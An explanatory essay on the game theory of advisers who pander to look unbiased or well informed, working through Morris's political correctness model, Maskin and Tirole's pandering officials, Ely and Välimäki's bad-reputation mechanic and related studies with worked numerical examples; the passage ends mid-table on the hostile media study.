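# Pandering by advisers who want to appear unbiased

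## What does it mean for an adviser to pander?

In the economics of advice, an adviser panders when she reports what her audience will approve of instead of what her own evidence shows. The adviser can be anyone who knows more than the audience and reports to it, such as a civil servant, a doctor, a newspaper, or an AI assistant. The audience acts on the report and forms an opinion of the adviser. Economists have used game theory to study such exchanges since the early 1980s, and have found that even an unbiased adviser may pander because she cares what the audience will think of her.

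A minister who wants to raise the minimum wage asks an economist whether the rise will cause job losses. He hopes it won't and thinks it probably won't. Economists call the fact he wants to know the *state*. The state here is either that the rise causes job losses or that it doesn't. His *prior belief* is the probability he gives each possibility before he hears from the economist, say 70 percent for no losses and 30 percent for losses. The economist has read the studies and perhaps run some regressions of her own. What she has learned is her *signal*, which is private and imperfect evidence about the state.

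The evidence on whether minimum wage increases reduce employment is imperfect, and an honest economist could come down on either side. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, examined a 2024 law that raised fast-food wages in the state by about 7 percent. Across 32 versions of the analysis, the change in employment for each 1 percent rise in wages ranged from a fall of 0.29 percent to a gain of 0.26 percent. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reanalyzed the data behind two prominent papers that had found little or no job loss, and found losses, most clearly in restaurants. Part of the disagreement is over whether to divide employment by a population that itself tends to shrink after a wage rise.

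Feedback, the later evidence that shows the audience whether a report was true, won't settle the matter soon either, because here it is slow and unclear. One of the disputed papers pooled 138 minimum wage rises between 1979 and 2016, and economists still disagree about their effects. The minister may well leave office before he knows whether he got good advice.

So the economist's report is cheap talk, meaning that she loses nothing by sending it and nobody can prove it right or wrong when she makes it. Cheap talk can still be worth hearing. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) points out that the listener's response affects both sides. If the economist wants the same policy as the minister and cares about nothing else, she has no reason to mislead him, because she would regret his mistake too.

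### Learning about jobs and about the economist

Suppose that her signal is right 80 percent of the time and that she reports it honestly. Imagine 1,000 consultations like this one. In 300 of them the rise would cost jobs, and she reports losses in 240 of those. In the other 700 it would not, but her evidence misleads her in 140 and she reports losses there as well. That makes 380 reports of losses, of which 240 are right, so a minister who hears one should now put the probability of losses at 63 percent. This calculation is Bayes' rule. The probability of a state after a report is the share that this state contributes to all the occasions on which the audience would hear that report:

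P(losses, given a report of losses) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

A report of no losses, by the same arithmetic, raises his confidence that jobs are safe from 70 to 90 percent.

Now suppose the minister doubts the economist's impartiality, as he has some reason to. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) used machine learning to predict economists' politics from phrases in their articles. An earlier draft (2022) found that such predictions were correlated with published estimates in several policy fields. The correlation doesn't show that anybody cheats, but a minister who has heard of it might reasonably allow a one in five chance that this economist dislikes minimum wages on principle and would report job losses whatever her evidence.

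In 800 of the 1,000 consultations, then, he faces an unbiased economist, who reports losses 304 times and is right in 192. In the other 200 he faces the opponent, who reports losses every time and is right in 60. Altogether he hears 504 reports of losses, and 252 are right. A report of losses therefore raises the probability he assigns to losses from 30 percent to only 50 percent, rather than the 63 percent it would reach if he knew the economist was unbiased.

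He also updates his view of whether she is unbiased. Of those 504 reports, 304 come from unbiased economists, so the probability that she is unbiased drops from 80 to 60 percent. If she had reported no losses, it would have risen to 100 percent, because the opponent never reports that. Her reputation for being unbiased is this probability that she shares the audience's interests and pushes no favoured answer. If the jobs do disappear, her reputation recovers to 76 percent, still below the original 80, because the opponent would have been right too. If they don't, it falls to 44 percent.

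### Four reasons to agree with the minister

Suppose the economist's evidence points to job losses. She might still tell the minister that jobs are safe, for any of four motives.

The adviser has a reason to pander because she wants to look unbiased and, by the arithmetic above, reporting losses makes her sound like an ideologue. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) showed that this worry can silence even an adviser who wants exactly what her audience wants and cares about her reputation only so that they will listen to her next time.

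An economist advising a minister may also pander because she wants to look well informed. Her reputation for accuracy is how likely the minister thinks it is that she has good information. He thinks losses are unlikely, so if she reports losses he suspects a mistake, and badly informed economists make more mistakes than well-informed ones. Until he can check her report against what happened, the safest way for her to seem competent is to report what he already believes. In 2006, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro based a model of slanted news on this motive.

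People often treat these two motives as one, under the word "reputation", and in the example so far both lead the economist to report that jobs are safe. But the motives conflict if the minister still expects no job losses and now suspects that she is a campaigner for higher wages, who would report no losses whatever she found. She should then report losses to look unbiased, since the campaigner never would, but report none to look well informed, since that is what the minister expects. In general, an adviser has reason to avoid the answer a biased adviser would give if she wants to look unbiased, and to give the answer her audience expects if she wants to look accurate, so whether the two motives agree depends on which bias the audience suspects.

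The audience also learns about the two qualities in different ways. *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2017) models a decision maker who is unsure of both an adviser's ability and her integrity. When every adviser reports truthfully, he can learn a good deal about ability by comparing reports with outcomes, but he learns nothing about integrity, because biased and unbiased advisers behave alike. Once biased advisers start to slant their reports, he can learn about integrity, but ability becomes harder to judge. Pavesi and Scotti conclude that a decision maker who cares mostly about future choices can be better off with some lying now, because it helps him pick his next adviser.

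A third motive doesn't depend on reputation, as the economist may simply want the minister to accept her recommendation today. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) gives a numerical example that fits the minister with little change. Suppose he asks whether a higher minimum wage or a tax credit would do more for low earners, and he is free to shelve both. The wage rise is worth either 1 or 7, and the credit is worth either 4 or 6. The two possible values for each policy are equally likely, and only the economist knows the actual ones. She values either policy as he does, but shelving both is worth 5.2 to him and nothing to her.

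If she is honest, she recommends the wage rise only when it is worth 7, and he accepts. She recommends the credit whenever the wage rise is worth 1. The credit is then worth 5 on average, which is less than 5.2, so he shelves both. She foresees this and is tempted to recommend the wage rise even when it is worth 1, since 1 is better than nothing. In equilibrium, when the wage rise is worth 1 and the credit is worth only 4, she recommends the wage rise a third of the time. This makes her recommendations of the credit a little more convincing, and he accepts them one time in four.

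She panders toward the wage rise even though its average value is lower, 4 against 5, because what matters is how good a policy looks once she has recommended it over the other. Chung and Harbaugh (2017), in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, use a similar game to show that the motives can also combine. If the minister suspects her of favouring one policy, recommending the other makes her look unbiased, which makes him more likely to accept her recommendation.

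The last motive for pandering is that the minister may simply enjoy being agreed with. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, call this psychological utility, and suggest that it could come from self-esteem or from avoiding the mental effort of changing one's mind. An economist who depends on the minister's business will give him what he enjoys. He need not draw any conclusion about her honesty or skill, and he may know that he is giving up information for comfort.

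Gentzkow and colleagues distinguish this taste from a more respectable reason for preferring like-minded advisers. A minister who has time only for a yes or a no will want it from someone who would raise the alarm at the same point he would. The advice he gets is then slanted, meaning it tilts systematically in one direction, though nobody has pandered to him.

The remedy for pandering depends on the motive. Proof that the economist has no stake in the answer would remove her need to look unbiased. It would not stop her from pandering to a minister who likes agreement, and it would do little to stop her if she fears that he will shelve her proposal.

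### Why an expected slant costs a report its value

If the minister knows that economists have reasons to shade their reports, he will allow for it. The economist knows this and adjusts in turn. In an equilibrium, this mutual adjustment has stopped. She has a rule for turning evidence into reports, and he has a rule for turning reports into beliefs and decisions. Neither could do better by changing only their own rule, and he updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, given how she actually reports. Farrell and Rabin warn that equilibrium is a technical condition, and that an outcome can satisfy it without being at all plausible.

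Cheap talk always has at least one equilibrium in which reports carry no information and the audience ignores them. Economists call this a babbling, or uninformative, equilibrium. If the minister ignores the economist, she has no reason to base her reports on her evidence, and if she doesn't, he is right to ignore her. Farrell and Rabin think this is an absurd prediction when the two sides want the same thing and share a language. In some other cases, though, every equilibrium is uninformative. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of his course at MIT, gives the example of an adviser who wants the same decision whatever the facts.

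The minister can sometimes correct for a slant he expects. Gentzkow and colleagues observe that if a source always adds the same constant to the true figure, a reader who knows the constant can subtract it. But the economist can respond to the correction. Suppose job losses could be anything from zero to 100,000, all equally likely, and she wants him to believe the figure is 10,000 higher than it is. If he subtracts 10,000 from her figure, she adds 20,000 to the true one, which leaves his estimate 10,000 too high.

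*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the paper that founded the study of cheap talk, shows that an adviser in her position can credibly report only which of a few broad ranges the truth lies in. With these numbers, and if she minds errors in either direction equally, she can convey at most whether losses are below or above 30,000. The minister acts on the midpoint of the range, 15,000 or 65,000. When the truth is exactly 30,000, she would like him to believe 40,000, and the two midpoints are equally far from that, so she has nothing to gain by naming the wrong range. If she wanted to add 25,000 or more, she could not credibly convey anything about the losses.

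When the advice is a plain yes or no, the minister can't correct for pandering by subtracting a constant. In the 1,000 consultations, suppose that unbiased economists, anxious not to sound like opponents of the minimum wage, report no losses in half the cases where their evidence points to losses, and that the minister knows this. A report that jobs are safe now leaves him 78 percent sure that they are, down from 90 percent when unbiased economists reported honestly. A report of losses leaves him 44 percent sure of losses, down from 50. If unbiased economists always report that jobs are safe, he is 70 percent sure of safety after a report that jobs are safe and 30 percent sure of losses after a report of losses, which is what he believed before he asked.

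Pandering also hurts advisers who report honestly. When an economist's evidence shows that jobs are safe, the minister now believes her less firmly than he should. An economist who still reports job losses damages her reputation for being unbiased more than before. If her unbiased colleagues withhold half of their warnings, a warning from her lowers the minister's probability that she is unbiased to 43 percent, rather than 60 percent.

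## Why would an honest adviser lie in order to look unbiased?

Even an economist who cares only about good policy may hide evidence of job losses so that the minister will listen to her next time. Morris worked out when this motive is strong enough to make her lie, and how the lie harms the minister.

Morris's example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. If she tells the policy maker this, he learns something useful about the policy, but he also thinks she is more likely to be racist and will give her advice on other questions less weight.

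### Two decisions and one economist

The model has two periods, with one decision in each. In the minister's case, the wage rise either leads to job losses (state 1) or doesn't (state 0). Morris makes the two states equally likely, so this minister, unlike the one in the earlier examples, has no leaning for the economist to pander to. The economist receives a signal that matches the state with probability γ (gamma), which is strictly between one half and 1. She then reports either 1 or 0.

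The minister then chooses a number, *a*, which could be how far he cuts back the planned rise, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (he drops it). His payoff falls by the squared distance between *a* and the state, so he does best to set *a* equal to the probability he gives to losses. If he thinks losses are 58 percent likely, he cuts the rise by 58 percent.

With probability λ, the economist is what Morris calls a good adviser, whose aims are the same as the minister's. Otherwise she is a bad adviser, in this case an opponent of minimum wages, who wants *a* to be as high as possible whatever the facts. After the decision, everybody sees whether the jobs were lost, and the minister revises λ. The same economist then advises him on a second question, with a new state and a new signal.

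Game theorists solve a model like this from the end. After the second decision the economist has no reputation left to protect, so if she is unbiased she tells the truth, and if she is an opponent she reports losses. A report of no losses can then come only from an unbiased economist, and the minister sets *a* to 1 − γ. After a report of losses, Bayes' rule gives

P(losses, given a report of losses) = (1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ)

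If γ is 3/4, this is 75 percent when the minister is certain that she is unbiased and 58 percent when he thinks the odds are even. When he is certain that she is an opponent, it is 50 percent, which is what he believed before he asked. Both kinds of economist therefore want to begin the second period with a high λ. The unbiased one wants him to make fewer mistakes, and the opponent wants her warnings to influence him more.

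### A correct warning still costs her

In the first decision, γ is again 3/4 and the economist is again as likely to be unbiased as not. Suppose for now that unbiased economists tell the truth and opponents always report losses.

In 1,000 hypothetical cases where the rise does cost jobs, 375 of the 500 unbiased economists and all 500 opponents report losses. Only 375 of the 875 correct warnings come from unbiased economists, so an economist's reputation falls from 0.50 to 0.43 when she correctly warns of losses. In 1,000 cases where jobs are safe, 125 unbiased economists and all 500 opponents report losses, so a false warning lowers her reputation to 0.20. A report of no losses raises it to 1, even if the jobs then disappear, because only unbiased economists make such reports.

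Being right reduces the damage to an adviser's reputation but doesn't eliminate it. Even an economist who knew for certain that jobs would be lost would improve her reputation by denying it.

An unbiased economist with evidence of losses has to weigh this against the harm a lie does today. With these numbers, lying doubles the expected squared error of the first decision, from about 0.22 to 0.44, and lowers that of the second from 0.206 to 0.188. She will lie only if the second decision matters at least about 12 times as much to her as the first. If the minister starts out nearly sure that she is an opponent, a factor of six is enough. The surer he is at the start that she is unbiased, the larger the factor, without limit, because one report can hardly change his mind about her.

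The opponent also has a reputation to protect. If she cares equally about the two decisions, she still always reports losses. If the second matters ten times as much to her, she reports losses only 29 percent of the time when her evidence points to no losses, and otherwise tells the truth. This gives the unbiased economist less reason to lie, because a warning is now weaker evidence that the adviser is an opponent. The second decision would have to matter nearly 50 times as much as the first before the unbiased economist lied.

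### Why a stronger wish to stand out defeats itself

The first of Morris's two general propositions applies to every first-period equilibrium in which reports carry some information. In these equilibria, an unbiased adviser always reports 0 when her evidence points to 0, and reports 1 at least some of the time when it points to 1. A biased adviser reports 1 more often than an unbiased one. Reporting 0 always improves an adviser's reputation and reporting 1 always damages it, whatever the state turns out to be.

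According to the second proposition, if the unbiased adviser cares enough about the second decision relative to the first, the only equilibrium is uninformative, so the minister learns nothing about jobs or about the economist.

This is odd, because in most signalling models a strong wish to prove one's quality helps the audience. A person who wants it enough makes a sacrifice that others refuse to make, which shows her quality. In Morris's model, what the economist loses by lying depends on how much the minister believes the reports he hears, and she loses less as lying becomes more common. The table compares an unbiased economist who always reports her evidence with one who withholds half of her warnings. In both columns the opponent always reports losses.

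| | Unbiased economist always honest | She withholds half her warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Minister's probability of losses after a report of losses | 58% | 55% |
| His probability of losses after a report of no losses | 25% | 42% |
| Her reputation after a correct warning | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Her reputation after a false warning | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Her reputation after a report of no losses | 1 | 1 |

Once the adviser withholds half her warnings, the minister does nearly the same thing whatever she tells him, so a lie does only a third as much harm as before. It also protects her reputation more than before. The second decision now has to matter only about three times as much as the first to make lying worthwhile, so she has more reason to withhold the rest of her warnings.

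For the opponent, reporting losses used to raise the cut in the wage rise from 25 to 58 percent, which was worth the damage to her reputation. Now it raises the cut only from 42 to 55 percent and damages her reputation more. If the two decisions matter equally to her, she does better to report no losses, whatever her evidence. But when opponents also report no losses, that report no longer shows that an adviser is unbiased, so the unbiased economist has withheld her information without setting herself apart.

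In this model, the adviser lies in the direction opposite to the bias the minister suspects. The adviser can't be lying to match the minister's prior belief, because the minister began with no leaning either way.

The lies also don't shift policy in either direction on average. The minister knows how often the economist withholds a warning and allows for it, so his belief, averaged over everything he might hear, equals his initial belief. In the first column of the table, he hears of losses in 750 consultations out of 1,000 and cuts the rise by 58 percent, and in the other 250 he cuts it by 25 percent. The average cut is 50 percent in both columns. But the lies make his decisions fit the facts less well. With no advice, his average squared error would be 0.25. The partly trusted economist lowers it to 0.229 if she is honest when unbiased, but only to 0.246 if she withholds half her warnings.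 Somebody who checked ministers' decisions only for bias in one direction would miss this harm. A minister who did not know about the withheld warnings would trust her reassurance too much and worry too little about jobs.

### Loury's version

Morris was formalizing an argument by the economist Glenn Loury. In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994), Loury asks why people who share a community's values keep quiet about their doubts. He starts from the observation that people listening to political speech want to know what the speaker is really after, so they ask, "What type of person would say such a thing?" Loury thinks this is a sensible defence against manipulation, even if high-minded people disapprove of it.

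He argues that the people most loyal to a community's values are usually the ones who most want to stay in good standing there. The community shuts out anyone who speaks in ways that offend those values. So a person who speaks that way anyway is probably less loyal than most, because loyal people had more to lose and stayed silent. In a south Florida neighbourhood where everyone hates Castro, someone who proposes even studying normal relations with Cuba signals that he doesn't care what his neighbours think of him. The inference is correct as long as loyal people keep quiet, and they keep quiet because speaking would make them look disloyal.

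Loury compares the result to Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. Moderates keep their opinions to themselves for fear of being taken for zealots, while the zealots go on talking, so public debate can look more polarized than opinion is.

Loury's best-known case fits the theory poorly, as he admits. Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, had to resign in 1988 after a speech on the fiftieth anniversary of the Kristallnacht pogrom, in which he bluntly described how Hitler had appealed to ordinary Germans. Nobody accused him of antisemitism, and his long record as an opponent of Nazism was well known, so the speech can hardly have changed his listeners' view of his loyalties. Loury suggests that some of them thought they had to punish him anyway, or real neo-Nazis would feel freer to speak. The American debate over sanctions on South Africa in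 the 1980s is closer to the theory. A university president who doubted that selling South African investments would help black South Africans knew that students would see such doubts as obstruction.

Loury takes the punishment for offensive speech as given, but Morris doesn't need that assumption. His adviser faces no ostracism and has no wish to belong. His model also predicts which statements will count as offensive, namely those that a biased adviser would make more often. Morris excludes a harmless kind of political correctness, in which speakers replace one word with another and everyone still understands them.

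### What the result depends on

Morris tested his conclusion by changing his assumptions, and several of the changes undo it. The most important change concerns the bias that the audience suspects. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied an adviser who might be a friend or an enemy and who builds trust by giving reliable information until there is more to gain by exploiting that trust. Bénabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, added advisers whose own information is imperfect. In both papers, the enemy wants the opposite of what the audience wants. Such an enemy gives wrong reports more often than a friend does, so a correct report improves the adviser's reputation. Sobel, Bénabou and Laroque assumed that the friend tells the truth, and Morris points out that she would choose to do so even if she cared about her reputation.

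An unbiased adviser will also report honestly when the audience suspects two opposite biases equally. Suppose the economist is unbiased with probability one half, and otherwise is equally likely to be an opponent of minimum wages or a campaigner for them. If each type reports as she would like to, a correct report of either kind raises the economist's reputation from 0.50 to 0.60, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.33. An unbiased economist therefore does best to report what her evidence favours. This holds only when there are just two possible answers. If she could report any figure for job losses, unbiased advisers would shift their reports toward the middle to avoid looking like either extreme, and the minister would lose information in a different way.

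So the silence Morris describes arises only when the person being advised suspects the adviser of a bias in one known direction. A minister who has hired a think tank with a known funder has such a suspicion, but a minister who knows nothing about his adviser's politics may not.

An unbiased adviser is more likely to distinguish herself from a biased one if she dislikes lying for its own sake, because lying then bothers her even when nobody believes her. If she makes the decision herself instead of advising on it, she can choose a policy so far from the suspected bias that no biased adviser would copy it. That choice shows that she is unbiased, although the policy may be a poor one.

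Better evidence can also keep advisers honest. If an adviser's signal were always right, the minister could treat any false report as proof of bias, and either kind of adviser would tell the truth if she cared enough about the second decision. The same holds if she can show afterwards what evidence she had. Morris's result therefore applies to judgements that an expert can't fully document. It also assumes that the minister can neither pay her for being right nor commit in advance to a rule for acting on her reports. He would usually want to do one or the other if he could, so the model fits public debate better than a relationship governed by a contract.

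Morris also assumes that the audience knows how well informed the adviser is. In Pavesi and Scotti's model, the decision maker is unsure of the adviser's ability as well as her bias, and the adviser can gain by being right. They find that honest reporting is then possible even if an unbiased adviser does not care about the current decision, as long as biased advisers value their future enough. Without the doubt about ability, only uninformative reporting is possible. Since real audiences are rarely sure how good an expert is, completely uninformative advice is probably less common than Morris's second proposition suggests.

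Morris extended the model to an endless series of decisions and found that a long career, in which many later decisions depend on the adviser's reputation, could make the problem better or worse. The adviser still says nothing useful whenever the current decision is unimportant enough. Morris also gives conditions under which even a perfectly patient unbiased adviser would not always tell the truth, though they don't hold for the squared losses of his main model. Take an economist whom the minister believes to be almost certainly an opponent, with γ again at 3/4. A lie today adds 0.19 to the expected error. If she tells the truth instead, she will clear her name the first time her evidence points to no losses, and each new question gives her an even chance of that. Lying would only clear her name sooner, which reduces the expected error on later decisions by 0.06 in total, however long her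 career.

The audience's patience also matters. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) is about an expert who serves a series of clients, each only once. The clients foresee that she will distort her work to look unbiased, so they don't hire her. Pavesi and Scotti note that the problem goes away if the same patient client stays with her, because he benefits from what he learns about her.

### Whether the minister should judge his advisers

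Concern for reputation leads the honest adviser to lie in this model, but the minister would not always be better off without that concern. Morris compares his result with a case in which a new minister, who has the same aims but knows nothing about the first decision, makes the second decision. He finds three differences.

Through the discipline effect, an opponent who wants to protect her reputation sometimes admits that jobs are safe. Through the sorting effect, the minister learns which kind of economist is advising him. If the unbiased economist is honest and the opponent always reports losses, what he learns in the first period makes the economist's advice about a fifth more valuable in the second. The political correctness effect hurts the minister, because an unbiased economist may lie to look unbiased.

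Which effect is stronger depends on how important the two decisions are. If the first matters more than the second, there is an equilibrium in which the unbiased economist is honest, and the minister gains from judging her. If the second matters so much that first-period reports become uninformative, he gets no discipline, sorting or useful advice from them. But with even odds, and an opponent who cares equally about both decisions, this loss is avoidable as long as the first decision is at least a twelfth as important as the second. Morris observes that concern for reputation makes advice uninformative just when losing it does the least harm.

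Pavesi and Scotti look more closely at sorting, using a model in which the minister can replace his adviser after the first decision and keeps her only if her report proved correct. If only biased advisers lie, he always ends up with a better adviser for the second decision, because lying leads to mistakes and he dismisses advisers who make them. If only unbiased advisers lie, he never gets a better adviser this way. Their attempts to look unbiased make them wrong more often, so he dismisses people he should have kept and learns less about how able the remaining ones are. When both kinds lie, lying can help him only if biased advisers do it more often.

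A minister who cares mostly about later decisions can therefore end up worse off by making advisers care more about their reputations. In Pavesi and Scotti's model, all advisers report honestly only if they care a great deal about their future, but the lies that help the minister tell biased advisers from unbiased ones occur only when biased advisers care somewhat less.

### Advisers who defy the approved line

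*Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) presents a model in which it would be a mistake to trust people because they say the unpopular thing, even though a listener who has followed Morris's reasoning might do so, since saying it damaged their reputations. Chen and Ishida add a third decision and a third kind of adviser, who always tells the truth and never thinks about her reputation. Unlike in Morris's model, each adviser knows the state for certain.

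Suppose that the wage rise is harmless and all three kinds of economist know it. The plainly honest economist says so. An opponent is tempted to say so too, because if the minister takes her for the honest kind, he will believe her on the next question. Since so many opponents give this answer, an unbiased economist who plans ahead can set herself apart from them by reporting losses that she knows won't happen. The minister can tell that she isn't the plainly honest kind, and he ignores her second report. But he has also become more confident that she isn't an opponent, so he listens to her on the third decision.

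An honest adviser has to give up two decisions to win the third, so lying is worthwhile only if the third is important enough. Chen and Ishida's proof also requires that plainly honest advisers be common at the start, and that the benefit of a correct decision have no upper limit when the state is 1. They show that the strategy can't work with only two decisions, because there isn't enough time to benefit from it. An opponent would then value the better reputation just as much, and would also enjoy giving the wrong answer.

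The minister may even gain from this kind of lie, because it separates unbiased advisers from biased ones early. In Chen and Ishida's example of this, the first two decisions hardly matter.

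## When does looking unbiased mean agreeing with the audience?

An adviser looks unbiased by agreeing with the audience when the audience expects a biased adviser to disagree with it more often than an unbiased one would. For example, a minister who thinks a minimum wage won't reduce employment expects more disagreement from a biased economist if he suspects her of opposing minimum wages, but not if he suspects her of supporting them.

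People often worry that the person advising or governing them wants something different from what they want, without suspecting any particular bias. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) showed that this worry also gives the adviser or official a reason to agree with the audience, provided that the audience already leans toward one answer.

### Why officials choose the popular policy

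In Maskin and Tirole's model, an official chooses between two policies, voters decide whether to keep her, and whoever then holds office makes a second choice. Voters think one policy is probably right, but the official knows which one is. She may be congruent, meaning she wants what the voters would want if they knew what she knows, or she may want the opposite. She decides instead of advising, but voters learn about her from her choice much as a minister learns about an economist from her report.

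Suppose a town's residents think there is a 70 percent chance that a new road would serve them better than a light railway. An official knows which is better. She tells the truth if she shares the residents' interests and says the opposite if her interests conflict with theirs. The residents think the two kinds of official are equally common. In 1,000 towns like this, 350 of the 500 officials who share the residents' interests would say the road is better, and so would 150 of the other 500. An official who favors the road therefore raises the residents' estimate of the chance that she shares their interests from 50 to 70 percent, while one who favors the railway lowers it to 30 percent, even if the railway is better and she is trying to help.

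The residents are reasoning correctly. They can't check whether the official told the truth, so they use the best substitute they have, which is their own opinion. If they later discovered that the railway was the better choice, they would be certain that an official who had recommended it was on their side. Disagreeing with them hurts her reputation more when they are more confident. If they had been 90 percent sure of R, recommending L would have left them only 10 percent sure that she was on their side. If they had had no leaning, it would not have hurt her reputation at all. An official who always wants the opposite of what voters need is an extreme case, but Maskin and Tirole note that the result needs only an official who is at odds with voters more often than a congruent one.

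An official who values a second term less than getting her way now does what she thinks best, and voters use her choice to decide whether to keep her. If officials value a second term more, they all choose the popular policy, whatever they know or want, so voters learn nothing about them. To explain why an official would still fear the unpopular choice, Maskin and Tirole assume that a few officials don't care about re-election and do as they like. Those few who choose the unpopular policy are less likely than a new candidate to share the voters' interests. Since nobody else chooses it, voters would replace any official who did.

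Pandering can remove the reason for having elections. Suppose voters are right about the popular policy 60 percent of the time and 70 percent of officials share the voters' interests. Over two decisions, referendums would get 1.2 right on average, and an official whom nobody can dismiss would get 1.4 right. An elected official who panders and whoever follows her would get 1.3 right between them. Elections do best, at 1.44, but only if officials don't care too much about winning them. A panderer also has less reason to study the policy and more reason to pay for opinion polls.

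Maskin and Tirole cite Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate's finding that consumers pay less for electricity in American states that elect their regulators. This shows that elections change what officials do, but the lower prices could result from pandering or from good service.

Feedback can stop officials from pandering if it comes soon enough. Suppose a second term is worth three times as much to the official as getting her way on the first decision. If voters have more than a one in three chance of learning before the election whether she chose correctly, she makes the right choice, even when it goes against her own interests. Below one in three, it is again possible that everybody panders, though that isn't the only possible outcome.

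### Close elections and imperfect critics

Maskin and Tirole contrast their official with the leader in an earlier model by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts (2001). Voters in that model know that the leader wants what they want, but not how good her information is, so she wants to protect her reputation for accuracy. If she is far ahead, she can lose only if a policy visibly fails, so she does best to follow her information. If she is far behind, she needs a visible success, because a popular choice won't be enough to win. She may even choose a policy that she thinks is unpopular and wrong, if its results are more likely to show before the election and there is some chance that it will work. She has the most reason to pander when the race is close and voters probably won't learn how the policy turned out before the election.

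Canes-Wrone and Shotts later examined 235 presidential budget proposals from between 1972 and 1999. Newswise quotes their conclusion that presidents with approval ratings well above or below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions. That fits the model, although taking unpopular positions may also be one reason some of those presidents had low ratings.

Shotts uses Earl Warren as an example (Snyder 2011). In 1950 Warren, then governor of California, faced a difficult re-election campaign against an opponent who warned of Communist influence. He proposed a loyalty oath for all state employees, seven months after he had denounced one for the faculty of the University of California. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably achieve little.

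A critical press usually makes pandering less likely, but Shotts and Scott Ashworth found exceptions. In their model, voters keep an incumbent who made the popular choice unless somebody proves him wrong, but keep one who made the unpopular choice only if somebody proves him right. Even unbiased commentators make mistakes, and a politician considering an unpopular policy may fear that they will wrongly condemn it. He may therefore be more willing to choose that policy when the press criticizes only the clearest errors.

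### The mechanic who won't replace an engine

An adviser can also protect her reputation by avoiding one suspect answer, whatever the audience believes. Morris's economist does this when she withholds a warning, and Ely and Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003) shows how much damage it can do. In their model, a mechanic serves a long line of motorists, once each. Every car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants the car to get the right repair, while a crooked one always replaces the engine. Motorists know the mechanic's past repairs but not whether the cars needed them.

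Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to both the motorist and an honest mechanic, the wrong one is worth -2 to each, and the first motorist thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the mechanic is crooked. Each engine replacement doubles the odds that he is crooked, because a crook always replaces the engine and an honest mechanic does so half the time. After four replacements in a row, the probability that he is crooked is 64 percent, and after five it is 78 percent. Motorists who expect honest mechanics to do the right repair will hire the mechanic until that probability exceeds 67 percent.

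An honest mechanic who has replaced four engines in a row will therefore lose all his future customers if he replaces a fifth. If the next car needs a new engine, he gains 1 by replacing it. If he does a useless tune-up instead, he loses 2 but proves that he isn't a crook, so he prefers the tune-up if his future business is worth more than three satisfied customers. The fifth motorist can work out that an honest mechanic would give her a tune-up whatever was wrong with her car and a crooked one would give her a new engine, so she stays away. A fourth replacement would then also end the business, so the fourth motorist stays away for the same reason. The same reasoning applies to each earlier motorist, so even the first doesn't hire the mechanic, though she is 90 percent sure that he is honest.

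Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, proves this for the case in which motorists always hire a mechanic who has shown that he is honest. Without that assumption, some motorists may hire him, but his gains and theirs shrink to zero as he becomes more patient.

The result holds only if customers are free to stay away and every repair policy they would want risks making the mechanic look crooked. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, think it may also apply to doctors, stockbrokers and the International Monetary Fund. They find that telling motorists how past repairs turned out helps only if the information is perfectly accurate, so feedback is a weaker remedy here than for Maskin and Tirole's official. Having enough mechanics who would never do a wrong repair to protect their reputations also helps. With the numbers above, a motorist will hire a mechanic if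 she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that he is one of these, however she expects other kinds of mechanic to behave.

The motorist has no view about her engine, so the mechanic isn't agreeing with anyone. If she thought the engine was probably beyond repair, he would improve his reputation by contradicting her.

Both he and Morris's economist have evidence that they can't show to anyone. Orzach (2025), in *Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, finds that an unbiased adviser may hide even facts that anyone could verify. This adviser can withhold a finding but can't invent one. If biased advisers are more likely to have a certain finding, perhaps because they went looking for it, then disclosing it makes an adviser look biased. When reputation matters enough, biased and unbiased advisers may both suppress the finding, even if they and the person they advise would all want to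 act on it.

Orzach's remedy is for researchers to commit in advance to a rule for what they will disclose. A journal could enforce this by requiring authors to publish every result listed in a plan they filed before seeing the data. He cites a survey in which nearly two-thirds of psychology professors said researchers couldn't mention some well-supported conclusions without punishment, though that figure doesn't measure how much they suppress out of fear.

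### Partisans who see the same news

The voters and motorists in these models update their beliefs correctly and allow for the chance that they are wrong about the facts. Real audiences may be less forgiving. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same six segments of American network news, 36 minutes in all, about the 1982 massacre in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut. Lebanese Christian militiamen had carried out the killings after Israeli forces moved into the area, and the broadcasts dealt largely with Israel's responsibility. Of the students, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed, and they usually watched in mixed groups.

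| | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of the programmes (1 = against Israel, 5 = fair, 9 = for Israel) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn more negative toward Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

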